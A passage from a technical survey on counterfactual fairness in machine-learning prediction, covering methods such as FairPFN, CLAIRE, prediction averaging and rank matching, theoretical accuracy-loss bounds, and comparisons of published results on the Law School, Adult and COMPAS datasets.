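Tests on 600 simulated datasets compared FairPFN with other methods, some of which had access to the true causal quantities. On 40 per cent of the datasets, no other method beat it on fairness or accuracy without doing worse on the other. On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of the protected attribute on its predictions was below 0.01. No law student's predicted probability differed by as much as 0.05 between the actual and counterfactual cases, but some people's in Adult differed by up to 0.2. These counterfactuals also came from assumed causal graphs.

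FairPFN handles only one protected attribute, which must have two values and not be caused by any other variable. When Robertson and colleagues simulated data in which the attribute did have causes, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. Removing the effect of race in the law school data also made its predictions more strongly related to sex. Robertson and colleagues also tried a pre-trained version of CLAIRE on the Adult dataset and found it little better than a method designed for group fairness.

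Training on simulated causal systems does not seem to make a model fair by itself. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu and Khalil (2026) studied TabPFN, a related model that also learns from such systems but is trained to predict ordinary outcomes. TabPFN predicted more accurately than the baselines, but its gains in fairness were moderate and inconsistent.

Neither CLAIRE nor FairPFN solves the problem of the two models. CLAIRE's main safeguard is a code that is independent of the group, but such a code can pair students by equal rank or by opposite rank, so it does not choose between the models. CLAIRE's creators accept that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model. FairPFN approximates an average over the causal systems used in its training, weighted by how well each explains the table. The shift and mirror models explain the scores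 equally well, so adding more students to the table does not change their relative weights, which were set in training. The assumptions now come from the program that generated the training data instead of from the analyst, which would make them harder for an applicant or a court to question.

### What could count as evidence

Researchers can check individual counterfactuals directly only in simulations. Simulations are good for exposing failures, such as the residual method's failure in the test by Wu and colleagues. A method's success in a simulation is informative only if the simulated world resembles the real one in the ways that matter, so the most useful simulations deliberately break the method's assumptions.

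Real data can also contradict a causal graph. If race affects study hours only through having a job, then study hours should be unrelated to race among students with the same job status. If they are related, the graph is wrong or incomplete. Silva's criticism of the law school residuals was based on such a test. But these tests can't confirm a graph, because several graphs often imply the same independences. They also can't distinguish between the shift and mirror models, which have the same graph.

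That choice requires knowing how the attribute works. Coaching is a favourable case, since a school can test the same students before and after a course and see whether their ranking changes. No one can do this for race or sex, so the remaining evidence is the judgement of people who study schools, labour markets or courts. Their agreement deserves more weight if they come from rival schools of thought. It also deserves more weight if they chose their graphs before seeing which model was most accurate, because the wrong graph gave the most accurate model in CLAIRE's test. Where they disagree, a lender can still report its model's unfairness under each expert's graph, and a regulator can ask for the worst of those figures.

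## The least accuracy that exact counterfactual fairness costs

Once a school has chosen a causal model, it can calculate how much accuracy it must give up to be counterfactually fair under that model. The 2017 paper reported how much accuracy its own predictors lost on the law school data, but not whether better methods would lose less. Since 2023, researchers have developed exact methods that use all of a person's features, and have proved how small the loss can be.

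### Showing the predictor every version of a person

Suppose a predictor sees a person's actual record alongside the record that person would have had in every other group, but can't tell which of them is the actual one. Its output then can't depend on the person's group. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, turn this idea into an algorithm:

1. Infer the person's background factors u from the record, or draw a sample of them if the record only narrows them down.
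2. Use the causal model to generate the features the person would have had in each of the other groups.
3. Combine the actual and counterfactual features with a symmetric function, meaning one that ignores the order of its inputs. Their experiments use the average.
4. Train any predictor on this combination and u, without a fairness penalty.

In the admissions model, the student with X = 1.5 and A = 1 has a counterfactual score of 0.5, so the average of her two scores is 1 and u is 0.5. Had she been in group 0, her actual score would have been 0.5 and her counterfactual score 1.5, so the predictor would have received the same average and the same u. The general proof uses the same reasoning. For a given u, switching the group only changes the order of the versions, and the order doesn't affect a symmetric function's output. A path-specific form of the method keeps the features that lie on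 no unfair path at their actual values.

Zuo and colleagues present the method as a way to use information that a predictor based on non-descendants discards. If the causal model is exact, the gain is smaller than this suggests, because u already determines every version of the features and a flexible enough function of u could calculate the average. The average mainly helps a simple predictor such as a linear regression, or one whose inferred u misses part of the record.

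The guarantee no longer holds if u misses part of the record. In tests on real data, Zuo and colleagues used autoencoders as the causal model and sex as the protected attribute. On the Adult data, their method cut the measured total effect from about 0.23 to 0.016 or less. On the law school data, it cut the effect from 0.135 to 0.066 with one autoencoder, but only from 0.134 to 0.108 with another. In that last test, a penalty method with no guarantee reached a lower 0.099. The likely reason is that an autoencoder rebuilds records only approximately, so the average of a real record and a generated one isn't quite symmetric.

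### Averaging the two predictions

Zhou and colleagues average the predictions instead of the features. They assume that U is independent of A and that X and A together determine U, so each person has exactly one counterfactual record per group. Write φ(x, a) for an ordinary predictor and x′ for the features the person would have had in group a′. The fair prediction is

Ŷ = P(A = a) · φ(x, a) + P(A = a′) · φ(x′, a′).

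The weights are the groups' shares of the population. For the student with a score of 1.5, the best ordinary predictor gives 2 for the actual record and 1 for the counterfactual one, so the fair prediction is 1.5. For students in general, the fair prediction is the average of 2U + 1 and 2U, which is 2U + 0.5. The features must change along with the group, unlike in the averaging formula that Anthis and Veitch used.

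If the counterfactuals are correct, the average is fair even if the ordinary predictor is poor, because the same two predictions are averaged with the same weights for both versions of a person. A school could therefore average the predictions of a model it bought, without retraining it.

If φ is the most accurate ordinary predictor, the average is also the most accurate fair one. Only two records are compatible with a given value u of the background factors, one in each group, and a fair predictor has to give both the same number c. The expected squared error among people with that value is smallest when c is the average of the two groups' expected outcomes, weighted by group size. Since c can be chosen separately for each u, using this average at every u minimizes the overall error. The same argument works for log loss, the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities.

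Because A is independent of U, this weighted average is the expected outcome given U. A perfectly fitted FairLearning predictor that recovered U exactly would therefore do just as well. Zhou and colleagues add a proof that no fair predictor can do better, and a way to reach this accuracy from an existing model.

### The minimum loss for squared error

Let d(U) be the gap between the groups' expected outcomes among people with the same background factors:

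d(U) = E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0].

Write p₀ and p₁ for the groups' shares of the population. Averaging moves the predictions for group 1 by p₀d and those for group 0 by p₁d. The expected squared movement is p₁(p₀d)² + p₀(p₁d)², which simplifies to p₀p₁d². Since p₀p₁ is the variance of A, the smallest possible excess risk is

Var(A) · E[d(U)²].

In the admissions model, the variance of A is 0.25 and the gap is always 1, so exact fairness costs at least 0.25.

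| Predictor | In terms of U and A | Total effect | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor from X and A | 2U + A | 1 | 0 |
| Least-squares line from X alone | 1.8U + 1.8A − 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Best fair predictor | 2U + 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Same prediction for everybody | 0.5 | 0 | 4.25 |

The fair predictor keeps 94 per cent of the best predictor's advantage over a constant prediction (4.00 of 4.25). A school that leaves group membership out of its predictor has already given up 0.20 of the 4.25 and made its predictions less fair. It would lose only another 0.05 by switching to the fair predictor.

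The minimum loss grows with the square of the gap. If belonging to group 1 also raised grades directly by two points, the gap would rise from 1 to 3 and the minimum loss from 0.25 to 2.25. In the red-car example, race makes no difference to accidents among equally aggressive drivers, so the gap is zero and exact counterfactual fairness need not reduce accuracy.

The loss can also differ between groups. Suppose group 1 makes up 20 per cent of students. The variance of A, and therefore the minimum loss, falls to 0.16. But the fair prediction becomes 2U + 0.2, which is 0.8 points away from the best prediction for members of group 1 and 0.2 points away for everyone else. This adds a squared error of 0.64 for each member of group 1 and 0.04 for each other student. An average over all students would hide most of this difference.

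Demographic parity can lose much less accuracy than counterfactual fairness. In the example with two coins, suppose that the outcome is 1 exactly when X and A differ, and that A does not affect X. The perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity, so parity loses no accuracy. But the gap is 1 or −1 for everybody, so the best counterfactually fair predictor gives everyone 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25.

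### The minimum depends on the causal model

Nobody can calculate d(U) from the data alone, because it compares people with the same background factors. The mirror model, in which coaching reverses the order of the students, fits the scores and grades as well as the shift model does. In the mirror model, the expected grade of a student with background factor U is 2U in group 0 and 1 − 2U in group 1. The gap is 1 − 4U and its square averages 17, so the minimum loss is 4.25, compared with 0.25 in the shift model. The best fair predictor in the mirror model predicts a grade of 0.5 for every student.

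The same table of student data is therefore compatible with either a small loss of accuracy or the loss of all predictive power. Any figure for the minimum loss of accuracy that counterfactual fairness requires on a real dataset depends on the causal model assumed.

### Log loss and accuracy can disagree

For yes-or-no outcomes, log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Zhou and colleagues prove that the smallest increase in log loss under exact counterfactual fairness is the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which measures how much learning a person's group A reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y once U is known. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

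The table shows how this compares with accuracy, assuming two groups of equal size, people with the same U and a cut-off of 0.5.

| Outcome rates in the two groups | Fair prediction | Increase in log loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.012 nats | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.046 nats | 65% | 55% |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.119 nats | 75% | 75% |

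Suppose a lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying a loan is above one half. In the first and third rows, the ordinary model already approves both groups, so averaging changes no decision. In the second row, the ordinary model approves one group and rejects the other, and its decisions are correct for 70 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. A fair model must treat both groups alike, and the most accurate way to do that is to approve everyone, which is correct 55 per cent of the time.

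The third row has the largest increase in log loss but no loss of accuracy. The increase matters to a lender who uses the probability to set an interest rate, but not to one who only approves or rejects applications.

### When the counterfactuals are slightly wrong

Zhou and colleagues also bound the damage from errors in the counterfactuals. Let ε be the largest error in anyone's estimated counterfactual features, and let L be the most that the ordinary prediction can change per unit of change in the features. The total effect of the averaged predictor is then at most Lε. For squared error, its loss exceeds the fair minimum by at most

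Var(A) · (L²ε² + 2Lε · E|d(U)|).

In the admissions model, L is 2. Suppose the school believes that coaching adds 1.2 points when it really adds 1, so ε is 0.2. The averaged predictor then overcorrects, becoming 2U + 0.3 for group 1 and 2U + 0.7 for group 0. Its total effect is 0.4 and its excess risk is 0.49, which is 0.24 above the fair minimum. Both figures are the largest the bounds allow.

If the school instead believes that coaching adds 0.8 points, the total effect is again 0.4, but the excess risk is only 0.09. Underestimating the effect of coaching leaves part of the advantage in the predictions, which makes them more accurate. A school that picked the estimate with the most accurate predictions would therefore pick one that was too low.

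The bounds are reassuring only if we know how large ε is. If the mirror model is true and the school uses the shift model, the error in a group 1 student's counterfactual score is 2|X − 1|, which has no upper limit, so the bounds provide no guarantee.

A generated record may also look unlike anything in the training data, and the ordinary predictor may be unreliable on it. Zhou and colleagues therefore train that predictor on counterfactual copies as well, which leads to the same fair predictor if the counterfactuals are correct.

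### Simulations with known counterfactuals

The first of Zhou and colleagues' four simulations uses the same equations as the admissions model. The others replace X with its cube in the equation for the outcome, make the outcome yes-or-no, or do both. Zhou and colleagues compared three exact methods: a predictor based on U alone, the symmetric representation and the averaged prediction. With the true counterfactuals and the true U, all three had a total effect of zero, and averaging had the lowest error. A predictor based on U alone has the same minimum error in theory, so averaging presumably had a lower error because it was easier to fit to a limited sample.

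They then added random errors to the counterfactuals and to U. All three methods became less fair and less accurate, but averaging remained the fairest and most accurate at every level of noise. When they also shifted all the estimates slightly in one direction, the other two methods were fairer than averaging at low noise, though still less accurate.

For a more realistic test, they fitted an autoencoder to the law school data and used it to generate artificial students, with sex as the protected attribute. They used the true counterfactuals only for evaluation. Averaging, with the extra training on counterfactual copies, had a lower error and a lower total effect than either of the other exact methods. They also blended each fair predictor with the ordinary one in varying proportions, and averaging had the lowest error at any given total effect. Results were similar on Adult, where one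 autoencoder generated the people and another of the same type estimated their counterfactuals. This was probably easier than estimating them for real people.

### Matching ranks at each level of ability

The averaging formula needs a single counterfactual record for each person, a requirement that Generali Lince and colleagues drop. To construct counterfactuals, they hold only ability (U) fixed and redraw random disturbances, so fairness means demographic parity at each level of ability. They look for the most accurate predictor that meets this condition, using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

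The solution matches ranks:

1. Find the student's ability u from the record.
2. Find the student's rank r, the share of people with the same ability in the same group whose ordinary prediction is no higher.
3. For each group s, look up Q_s(r | u), the ordinary prediction at rank r among its members with ability u.
4. Average these values, weighted by group size:

Ŷ = Σₛ P(A = s) · Q_s(r | u).

Suppose a student at the 80th percentile among group 1 members with her ability has an ordinary prediction of 3.2. At the same ability, the 80th percentile in group 0 has a prediction of 2.6. If the groups are the same size, her fair prediction is the average, 2.9. Listing 2, from Rosenblatt and Witter, also matches percentiles, but it ranks each student against her whole group.

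The minimum excess risk equals the unfairness of the best ordinary predictor, measured as the average squared movement needed to make the groups' distributions match at each level of ability. If there are no disturbances, each distribution is a single point, and the average squared movement is Var(A) · E[d(U)²], as in the earlier formula.

Matching ranks can be more accurate than predicting from ability alone, because it retains useful information contained in the disturbances. Generali Lince and colleagues simulated a world in which ability raises scores in one group and lowers them in the other. Rank matching removed nearly all the unfairness with an RMSE of 0.585, against 0.642 for ability alone. A method that enforced parity only between whole groups had an RMSE of 0.495 but left a quarter of the original unfairness.

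### How much data the method needs

No two students have exactly the same ability, so the method divides ability into intervals and matches ranks within each one. The intervals must be narrow enough to group students of similar ability but wide enough that each contains enough students to rank reliably. Generali Lince and colleagues show that the best number of intervals grows roughly with the cube root of the number of records, n. With high probability, the remaining unfairness is then at most a constant times (log n / n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate than n^(−1/3) for estimating the best fair predictor, so halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as much data.

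The constant in the upper bound is so large that, with two groups of equal size and a smoothness constant of 1, the bound exceeds the greatest possible unfairness until there are about 2.6 million records. It therefore guarantees nothing for a dataset the size of the law school's. In simulations, unfairness was far below the bound, and close to zero with about 2,000 records. The method became unreliable when the smaller group made up less than 5 per cent of the data.

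The correction requires records but not outcomes, so a school could adjust a purchased model using this year's applicants before any of them has received a grade.

### Rank matching on the law school data

Generali Lince and colleagues tested the method on Black and white law students, estimating ability in three ways. Each figure in the table is a multiple of the unconstrained model's value. "Unfairness" compares the groups at equal estimated ability, and "parity gap" compares them as a whole.

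| How ability was estimated | Method | RMSE | Unfairness | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-knowledge model from 2017 | Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| | Parity between whole groups | 1.052 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| | Rank matching | 1.054 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | Ability alone | 1.003 | 0.347 | 0.687 |
| | Parity between whole groups | 1.024 | 15.485 | 0.004 |
| | Rank matching | 1.003 | 0.290 | 0.716 |
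| Autoencoder with distribution matching | Ability alone | 1.038 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| | Parity between whole groups | 1.024 | 0.432 | 0.004 |
| | Rank matching | 1.027 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

With the 2017 model, rank matching raised the error by 5.4 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for ability alone, and removed more than 99 per cent of the unfairness. However, the researchers estimated ability partly from the first-year grade the model was meant to predict. A school would not have that grade at admission, so the reported errors may be too low.

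The ordinary autoencoder seems to lose little accuracy because race had leaked into its estimate of ability. Comparing students with the same estimate therefore misses most of the difference between the groups, and the parity gap remained at 72 per cent of its original size. By this estimate, the unconstrained model already looked almost perfectly fair, which is also why one method could appear 15 times worse. Matching the groups' distributions of estimated ability largely solved the problem, and enforcing fairness then raised the error by 2.7 per cent.

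A direct comparison of rank matching with averaging shows that both accuracy and fairness depend on how a counterfactual is defined. On law school data with the autoencoder from Zhou and colleagues, the unconstrained model had an RMSE of 1.032 and a total effect of 0.136. Averaging removed the total effect and raised the RMSE to 1.057. Rank matching raised the RMSE only to 1.038, but its total effect was 0.148, slightly worse than with no correction. Rank matching does not guarantee that a particular student would have received the same prediction in the other group. An applicant who complains of being treated differently because of her race is asking for that guarantee, so part of rank matching's accuracy advantage over averaging comes from meeting a weaker requirement.

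### How much a small tolerance saves

Generali Lince and colleagues also work out the best predictor when a regulator tolerates a share α of the original unfairness. It is a blend of the best ordinary predictor and the best fair one:

Ŷ_α = √α · Ŷ_ordinary + (1 − √α) · Ŷ_fair.

Its excess risk is (1 − √α)² times that of exact fairness. Tolerating 25 per cent of the unfairness gives an equal blend and removes 75 per cent of the excess risk. Tolerating even 1 per cent removes 19 per cent of it. The rule comes from research on demographic parity. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) applies it to linear models and credits the constraint to Chzhen and Schreuder.

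In the admissions model, the equal blend is 2U + 0.5A + 0.25, the same predictor that a penalty weight of 0.25 produced. This measure of unfairness uses squared distances, and a quarter of the squared distance is half the distance. Under a rule that permits "25 per cent of the original unfairness", switching groups can therefore still change a student's prediction by half as much as before.

Guaranteeing with high probability that unfairness stays within a limit B means avoiding less of the accuracy loss. For this guarantee, the researchers give the ordinary predictor a weight of (B − δ) / 2V, where V is its estimated unfairness and δ is a margin for estimation error. Even if δ is negligible, at a limit of 25 per cent of V the guarantee reduces the weight from 0.5 to 0.125, and the share of the accuracy loss avoided from 75 to 23 per cent.

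### Fair prediction sets

A school may want a range of likely grades instead of a single number. Conformal prediction is a standard way to produce one. It uses a trained model and further records with known outcomes to find the distance from the prediction within which, say, 90 per cent of those outcomes fall. The range for a new applicant contains every outcome within that distance of the model's prediction. If new applicants resemble the earlier ones, the range contains the true outcome at least 90 per cent of the time.

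These ranges can be unfair in the same way as single predictions. If the noise in the admissions model has variance 1, the student with a score of 1.5 gets a range of 2 ± 1.64, but her counterfactual in group 0 gets 1 ± 1.64. In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) measure the distance from each possible outcome to the predictions for both versions of the person, then combine the distances with a symmetric function such as the average. Both versions of the student then get 1.5 ± 1.84, which is 12 per cent longer but still contains the true grade 90 per cent of the time. The proof of fairness uses the same two assumptions as the averaging method.

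On the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, making the ranges fair increased their average length from 2.85 to 3.11 grade units. The ordinary ranges for the actual and counterfactual student differed over about 40 per cent of the span they jointly covered, while the fair ranges were identical. Applying ordinary conformal prediction to the averaged predictor was also fair and gave a shorter range, 2.96. Guldogan and colleagues point out that their method does not change the underlying model's accuracy. It does not change that model's unfairness either, so if a school ranked applicants by the single prediction, the ranking would be no fairer.

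## How much accuracy has been lost on real datasets

The minimum loss of accuracy from exact fairness depends on a causal model that nobody can fully check, so most researchers measure the loss by experiment. They train an ordinary model and a fair one on a public dataset and compare their accuracy. They reuse the same few datasets, so the faults of those datasets affect nearly every published figure.

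### The datasets

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 20,412 to 21,790 | First-year grade | Race, sex | – |
| Adult | 31,979 to 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Race, sex | Below, 72–76% |
| COMPAS | About 6,170 | New arrest within two years | Race, sex | No arrest, 54.5% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Sex, age | Good, 70% |
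| Open University | 32,593 | Result of a course module | Disability | – |
| Student Performance | 395 (maths), 649 (Portuguese) | Final school grade | Sex | – |

The number of records varies because researchers drop different groups and incomplete entries. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* keeps only the white, Black and Asian people in Adult and uses five features besides race. This probably helps explain why its models are less accurate than most others on that dataset.

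Most researchers use the causal graph from the 2017 paper for the law school data. The full model in the EXOC paper explains only about 12 per cent of the variation in first-year grades, so a small percentage rise in error can remove much of a model's predictive value. Grades also exist only for admitted students, which raises the selection problem that Fawkes and colleagues described.

In the usual causal graph for Adult, race or sex influences education, marital status and occupation, and these influence income. The dataset's weakness is its income threshold of $50,000. *Towards Fair Machine Learning Software* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that men earning more than this make up 20.3 per cent of the records and women earning more than this make up 3.6 per cent. By these figures, about 30 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women are above the threshold, so a model that predicts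 a low income for every woman is right for about 89 per cent of them. Adult also records only which side of $50,000 a person is on, so nobody can use it to check whether a result would hold at another threshold.

The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 census. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues proposed replacing it with five prediction tasks drawn from newer Census Bureau surveys. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie used versions of these tasks with between 620,937 and 3.2 million records in *ABCFair* (2024). Many researchers still test on Adult, including Heilmann and colleagues, who did so in 2025 and left the newer income data to future work.

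COMPAS records arrests, not crimes, so unequal policing can bias the outcome. German Credit is too small to measure accuracy precisely. If a researcher holds back 30 per cent of it for testing, the test set has 300 people, and a measured accuracy of 75 per cent has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

The student records had no accepted causal graph, so Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, built one using a causal discovery algorithm that assumes linear relationships. They discarded any link weaker than 0.1.

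### Accuracy and unfairness before and after

The table below combines three studies from 2025. The figures for Fair K, CLAIRE and EXOC come from *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables*, those for Level 1 and Level 2 come from Kim and Kim, and the rest come from Heilmann and colleagues. "Copies" means training on counterfactual copies, and "adversarial penalty" is the method of Grari and colleagues. MSE is the square of RMSE. The figures after ± show the spread over five runs, which Kim and Kim don't report. Blank cells repeat the value above.

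| Dataset, attribute and measure | Fair method | Ordinary model | Fair model | Unfairness, ordinary | Unfairness, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, race, RMSE | Fair K | 0.883 ± 0.004 | 0.904 ± 0.005 | 82.7 | 3.98 |
| | CLAIRE | | 0.910 ± 0.003 | | 4.10 |
| | EXOC | | 0.902 ± 0.005 | | 3.88 |
| Law School, race and sex, RMSE | Level 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| Law School, sex, MSE | Copies | 0.767 ± 0.013 | 0.771 ± 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.012 |
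| | DCEVAE | | 0.754 ± 0.024 | | 0.210 |
| | Adversarial penalty | | 0.906 ± 0.000 | | 0.227 |
| | Logical rule | | 0.782 ± 0.002 | | 0.003 |
| Adult, race, accuracy (%) | Fair K | 79.1 ± 0.7 | 72.7 ± 0.4 | 6.99 | 1.62 |
| | CLAIRE | | 73.7 ± 0.4 | | 1.67 |
| | EXOC | | 74.8 ± 0.4 | | 1.58 |
| Adult, sex, accuracy (%) | Copies | 78.2 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.074 |
| | DCEVAE | | 83.1 ± 0.2 | | 0.109 |
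| | Adversarial penalty | | 77.7 ± 0.5 | | 0.216 |
| | Logical rule | | 75.8 ± 1.0 | | 0.065 |
| | Logical rules by subgroup | | 81.2 ± 0.1 | | 0.055 |
| COMPAS, race, accuracy (%) | Copies | 67.1 ± 1.0 | 66.1 ± 0.3 | 0.156 | 0.072 |
| | DCEVAE | | 66.5 ± 0.9 | | 0.188 |
| | Adversarial penalty | | 68.5 ± 0.2 | | 0.107 |
| | Logical rule | | 67.5 ± 0.3 | | 0.047 |
| | Logical rules by subgroup | | 65.1 ± 1.3 | | 0.045 |
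| Open University, disability, AUROC | Level 1 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.072 | 0.034 |
| Maths grades, sex, RMSE | Level 1 | 2.03 | 4.17 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Portuguese grades, sex, RMSE | Level 1 | 1.20 | 2.82 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The three studies measure unfairness differently:

- The EXOC paper reports the Wasserstein distance between predictions in different counterfactual worlds, which is how far one set of predictions would have to move, on average, to match the other. An autoencoder generates the counterfactual records.
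- Heilmann and colleagues report the average squared difference between each person's actual and counterfactual predictions. Their generator uses partial causal graphs from earlier papers.
- Kim and Kim also report a Wasserstein distance, but between the predictions for the real groups. This is a test of demographic parity, so their scores don't show whether any student's prediction would change.

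Kher and colleagues tested their neural causal models on the invented insurance customers and on data about crime in American communities. They published their results as a graph without numerical values, so they are not in the table.

On the law school data with race as the attribute, EXOC raised the error by 2 per cent and kept about two thirds of the full model's improvement over a constant prediction. The loss on Adult was much larger. Measured against a constant prediction, which is 72.4 per cent accurate on Adult, EXOC kept 36 per cent of the full model's advantage and Fair K kept only 4 per cent. EXOC also had a small lead over Fair K on the law school data, but only its lead on Adult is larger than the spread of the runs.

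The loss is smallest on COMPAS, where a single logical rule cut unfairness by 70 per cent with no measurable change in accuracy. Heilmann and colleagues then added a rule that age must not affect predictions for Black defendants. Unfairness fell further, from 0.047 to 0.032, but accuracy dropped from 67.5 to 64.5 per cent.

In the Adult results for sex, three of the five fair methods were more accurate than the ordinary model. Removing information cannot improve the best possible predictor, so the ordinary model was probably badly trained. The subgroup rules were 3 points more accurate than the ordinary model but about 2 points less accurate than DCEVAE, which reached 83.1 per cent. The single rule reached 75.8 per cent, roughly the accuracy of predicting a low income for everybody.

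### Does a stronger link between group and outcome explain the loss?

In theory, the minimum loss of accuracy grows with the difference that group membership makes to the expected outcome. Kim and Kim apply this reasoning to the Portuguese school data, where the error more than doubled, and conclude that the models must depend heavily on information related to gender.

Their own results point to another cause. Leaving sex out of the linear model for maths barely changed its error, which went from 2.03 to 2.01. The fair model lost accuracy because of the features that Level 1 discards. In the learned graph, sex influences study time, which influences the grade for the first period of the school year. The first- and second-period grades are therefore descendants of sex, so the fair model had to predict the final grade without them or eight other features. A Level 3 method would have subtracted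 the part of the earlier grades that sex explains and kept the rest, which in these data is probably most of their content.

Kim and Kim found the same thing on a smaller scale in a social science module at the Open University. Disability had only a weak effect on a student's highest qualification, with a weight of −0.14, but the fair model had to drop the qualification. The AUROC of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) fell from 0.71 without disability as an input to 0.65 in the fair version. The measured gap between the groups hardly changed, from 0.0342 to 0.0337. The forest lost more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing, so Kim and Kim understate the drop when they describe performance on these data as similar under every approach.

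Including race did not make the ordinary model more accurate on Adult either. The unaware model was 80.0 per cent accurate and the full model 79.1 per cent, yet all three fair methods lost at least 4 points. On the law school data, leaving out race did reduce accuracy, but the fair methods beat the unaware model. So in these studies the loss depends more on how much of each record the method discards, and does not follow the strength of the link. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to use one method and one kind of causal model on every dataset. Plečko and Bareinboim came closest to this, and in their results the loss depended mainly on which causal route they removed.

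### Earlier methods from software engineering

Software engineers developed two methods that use the word "counterfactual" in a looser sense. CFSA, from Wang and colleagues, cleans the training data:

1. For each training record, train a classifier on all the others. Use it to predict the outcome for the record and for a copy in which only the protected attribute has changed.
2. Rank the records by how much the prediction changes, giving extra weight to those where the decision flips.
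3. Remove high-ranking approvals from the favoured group and high-ranking rejections from the other group until both groups have the same approval rate. Relabel some of the removed rejections as approvals, and add artificial records where needed.
4. Average the predictions of a model trained on the cleaned data with those of an ordinary model.

Across eight datasets, CFSA significantly improved fairness in 98.4 per cent of test scenarios and significantly reduced accuracy in 22.3 per cent.

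*MirrorFair* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a second model on a "mirror" dataset in which everyone's protected attribute was reversed, then combined its predictions with those of the original model. Across eight tasks with a single protected attribute and four types of model, this roughly halved the measured bias and left overall performance almost unchanged. With logistic regression on the Adult dataset, for example, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions fell from 19 to 11 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 85 to 84 per cent.

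Neither method tests for counterfactual fairness, because both change the attribute but leave its other effects in place, as word swaps in text do. Both teams also score the finished models only by gaps between groups, such as differences in approval or error rates.

In one COMPAS result, Xiao and colleagues found that reversing race in the training data barely changed a logistic regression's predictions, although the groups' rates of favourable predictions differed by 18 points. MirrorFair reduced that gap to 6 points by giving favourable decisions to borderline members of the disadvantaged group. A defendant near the cut-off could then get a different decision purely because of race. This may be a reasonable way to narrow a group gap, but it makes the model less counterfactually fair.

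### Why published scores are hard to compare

The main difficulty is that each team has to generate its own counterfactuals, which favours methods trained on the same kind. In the table, the logical rule does much better than the adversarial penalty on Adult, scoring 0.065 against 0.216. When Heilmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with counterfactuals from the adversarial method's generator, the scores were 0.200 and 0.208, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. On COMPAS the logical rule was still clearly better, at 0.115 against 0.177.

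The choice of generator can even determine whether there is any unfairness to remove. Kusner and colleagues found that switching a law student's sex made almost no difference to the predictions. When Heilmann and colleagues made the same switch, their ordinary model's predictions typically changed by about 0.3 grade units (an average squared change of 0.096). Unless the predictors differ a great deal, at least one of the two causal models must be badly wrong about sex.

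Scores with the same name may also measure different things. The full model's Wasserstein distance on the law school data is 82.7 in the EXOC paper and 1.03 in Kim and Kim's.

Differences in tuning can be as large as the effects under study. Ordinary models are 78 per cent accurate on Adult in one paper and 85 per cent in another, a wider gap than most of the losses that researchers attribute to fairness. When Heilmann and colleagues doubled the weight on accuracy in their subgroup rules for Adult, accuracy unexpectedly fell from 81.2 to 76.9 per cent, and unfairness rose. The EXOC paper reports an error of 0.874 in one table and 0.867 in another for the same setting on its artificial law school data, although the reported spread is only 0.003.

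Kim and Kim's forests have an error of 0.71 on the law school data, far below the 0.86 or more that other researchers report for models with the same inputs. Including the test students in the training data could produce an error this low.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A single pair of performance and unfairness scores reflects one choice of fairness weight, so a method can look inaccurate because its designers chose a strict setting. Kher and colleagues therefore train each model at many weights, plot performance against unfairness and compare the areas under the curves. Their penalty on whole distributions did better than the earlier penalty of Grari and colleagues by this measure.

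The area is a fairer summary than a single point, but it can favour a method that does well only at levels of unfairness no regulator would accept. Kher and colleagues fitted straight lines to the points, which hides any bend in the curve. They also scored both penalties with the fairness measure that their own penalty minimizes, and their real dataset had only 200 test records.

Methods are easier to compare when their accuracy is about equal. On the artificial Adult data in the EXOC paper, Fair K was 74.5 per cent accurate with a distance of 1.55. With its control weight γ raised to 2, EXOC was 74.6 per cent accurate with a distance of 1.18. This is better evidence for EXOC than its scores at the default setting, where the two methods differ in both accuracy and unfairness.

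### The random-flipping baseline

Any model becomes fairer if its owner replaces some of its predictions with a constant. Fairea, a benchmark by Hort and colleagues, uses this as the minimum standard for a useful method. Wang and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Train an ordinary model and record its accuracy and its unfairness.
2. Pick 10 per cent of its predictions at random and change them to the most common outcome. Repeat with 20 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent.
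3. Join the resulting points into a line. A method passes if it reduces unfairness and lies on the better side of this line, or if it improves both fairness and performance.

On Adult, MirrorFair reduces the gap for sex from 19 points to 11, while accuracy falls from 85 to 84 per cent. This is clearly better than overwriting ordinary predictions with "low income". About 42 per cent of them would have to be overwritten to reduce the gap as much, and accuracy would fall to about 81 per cent.

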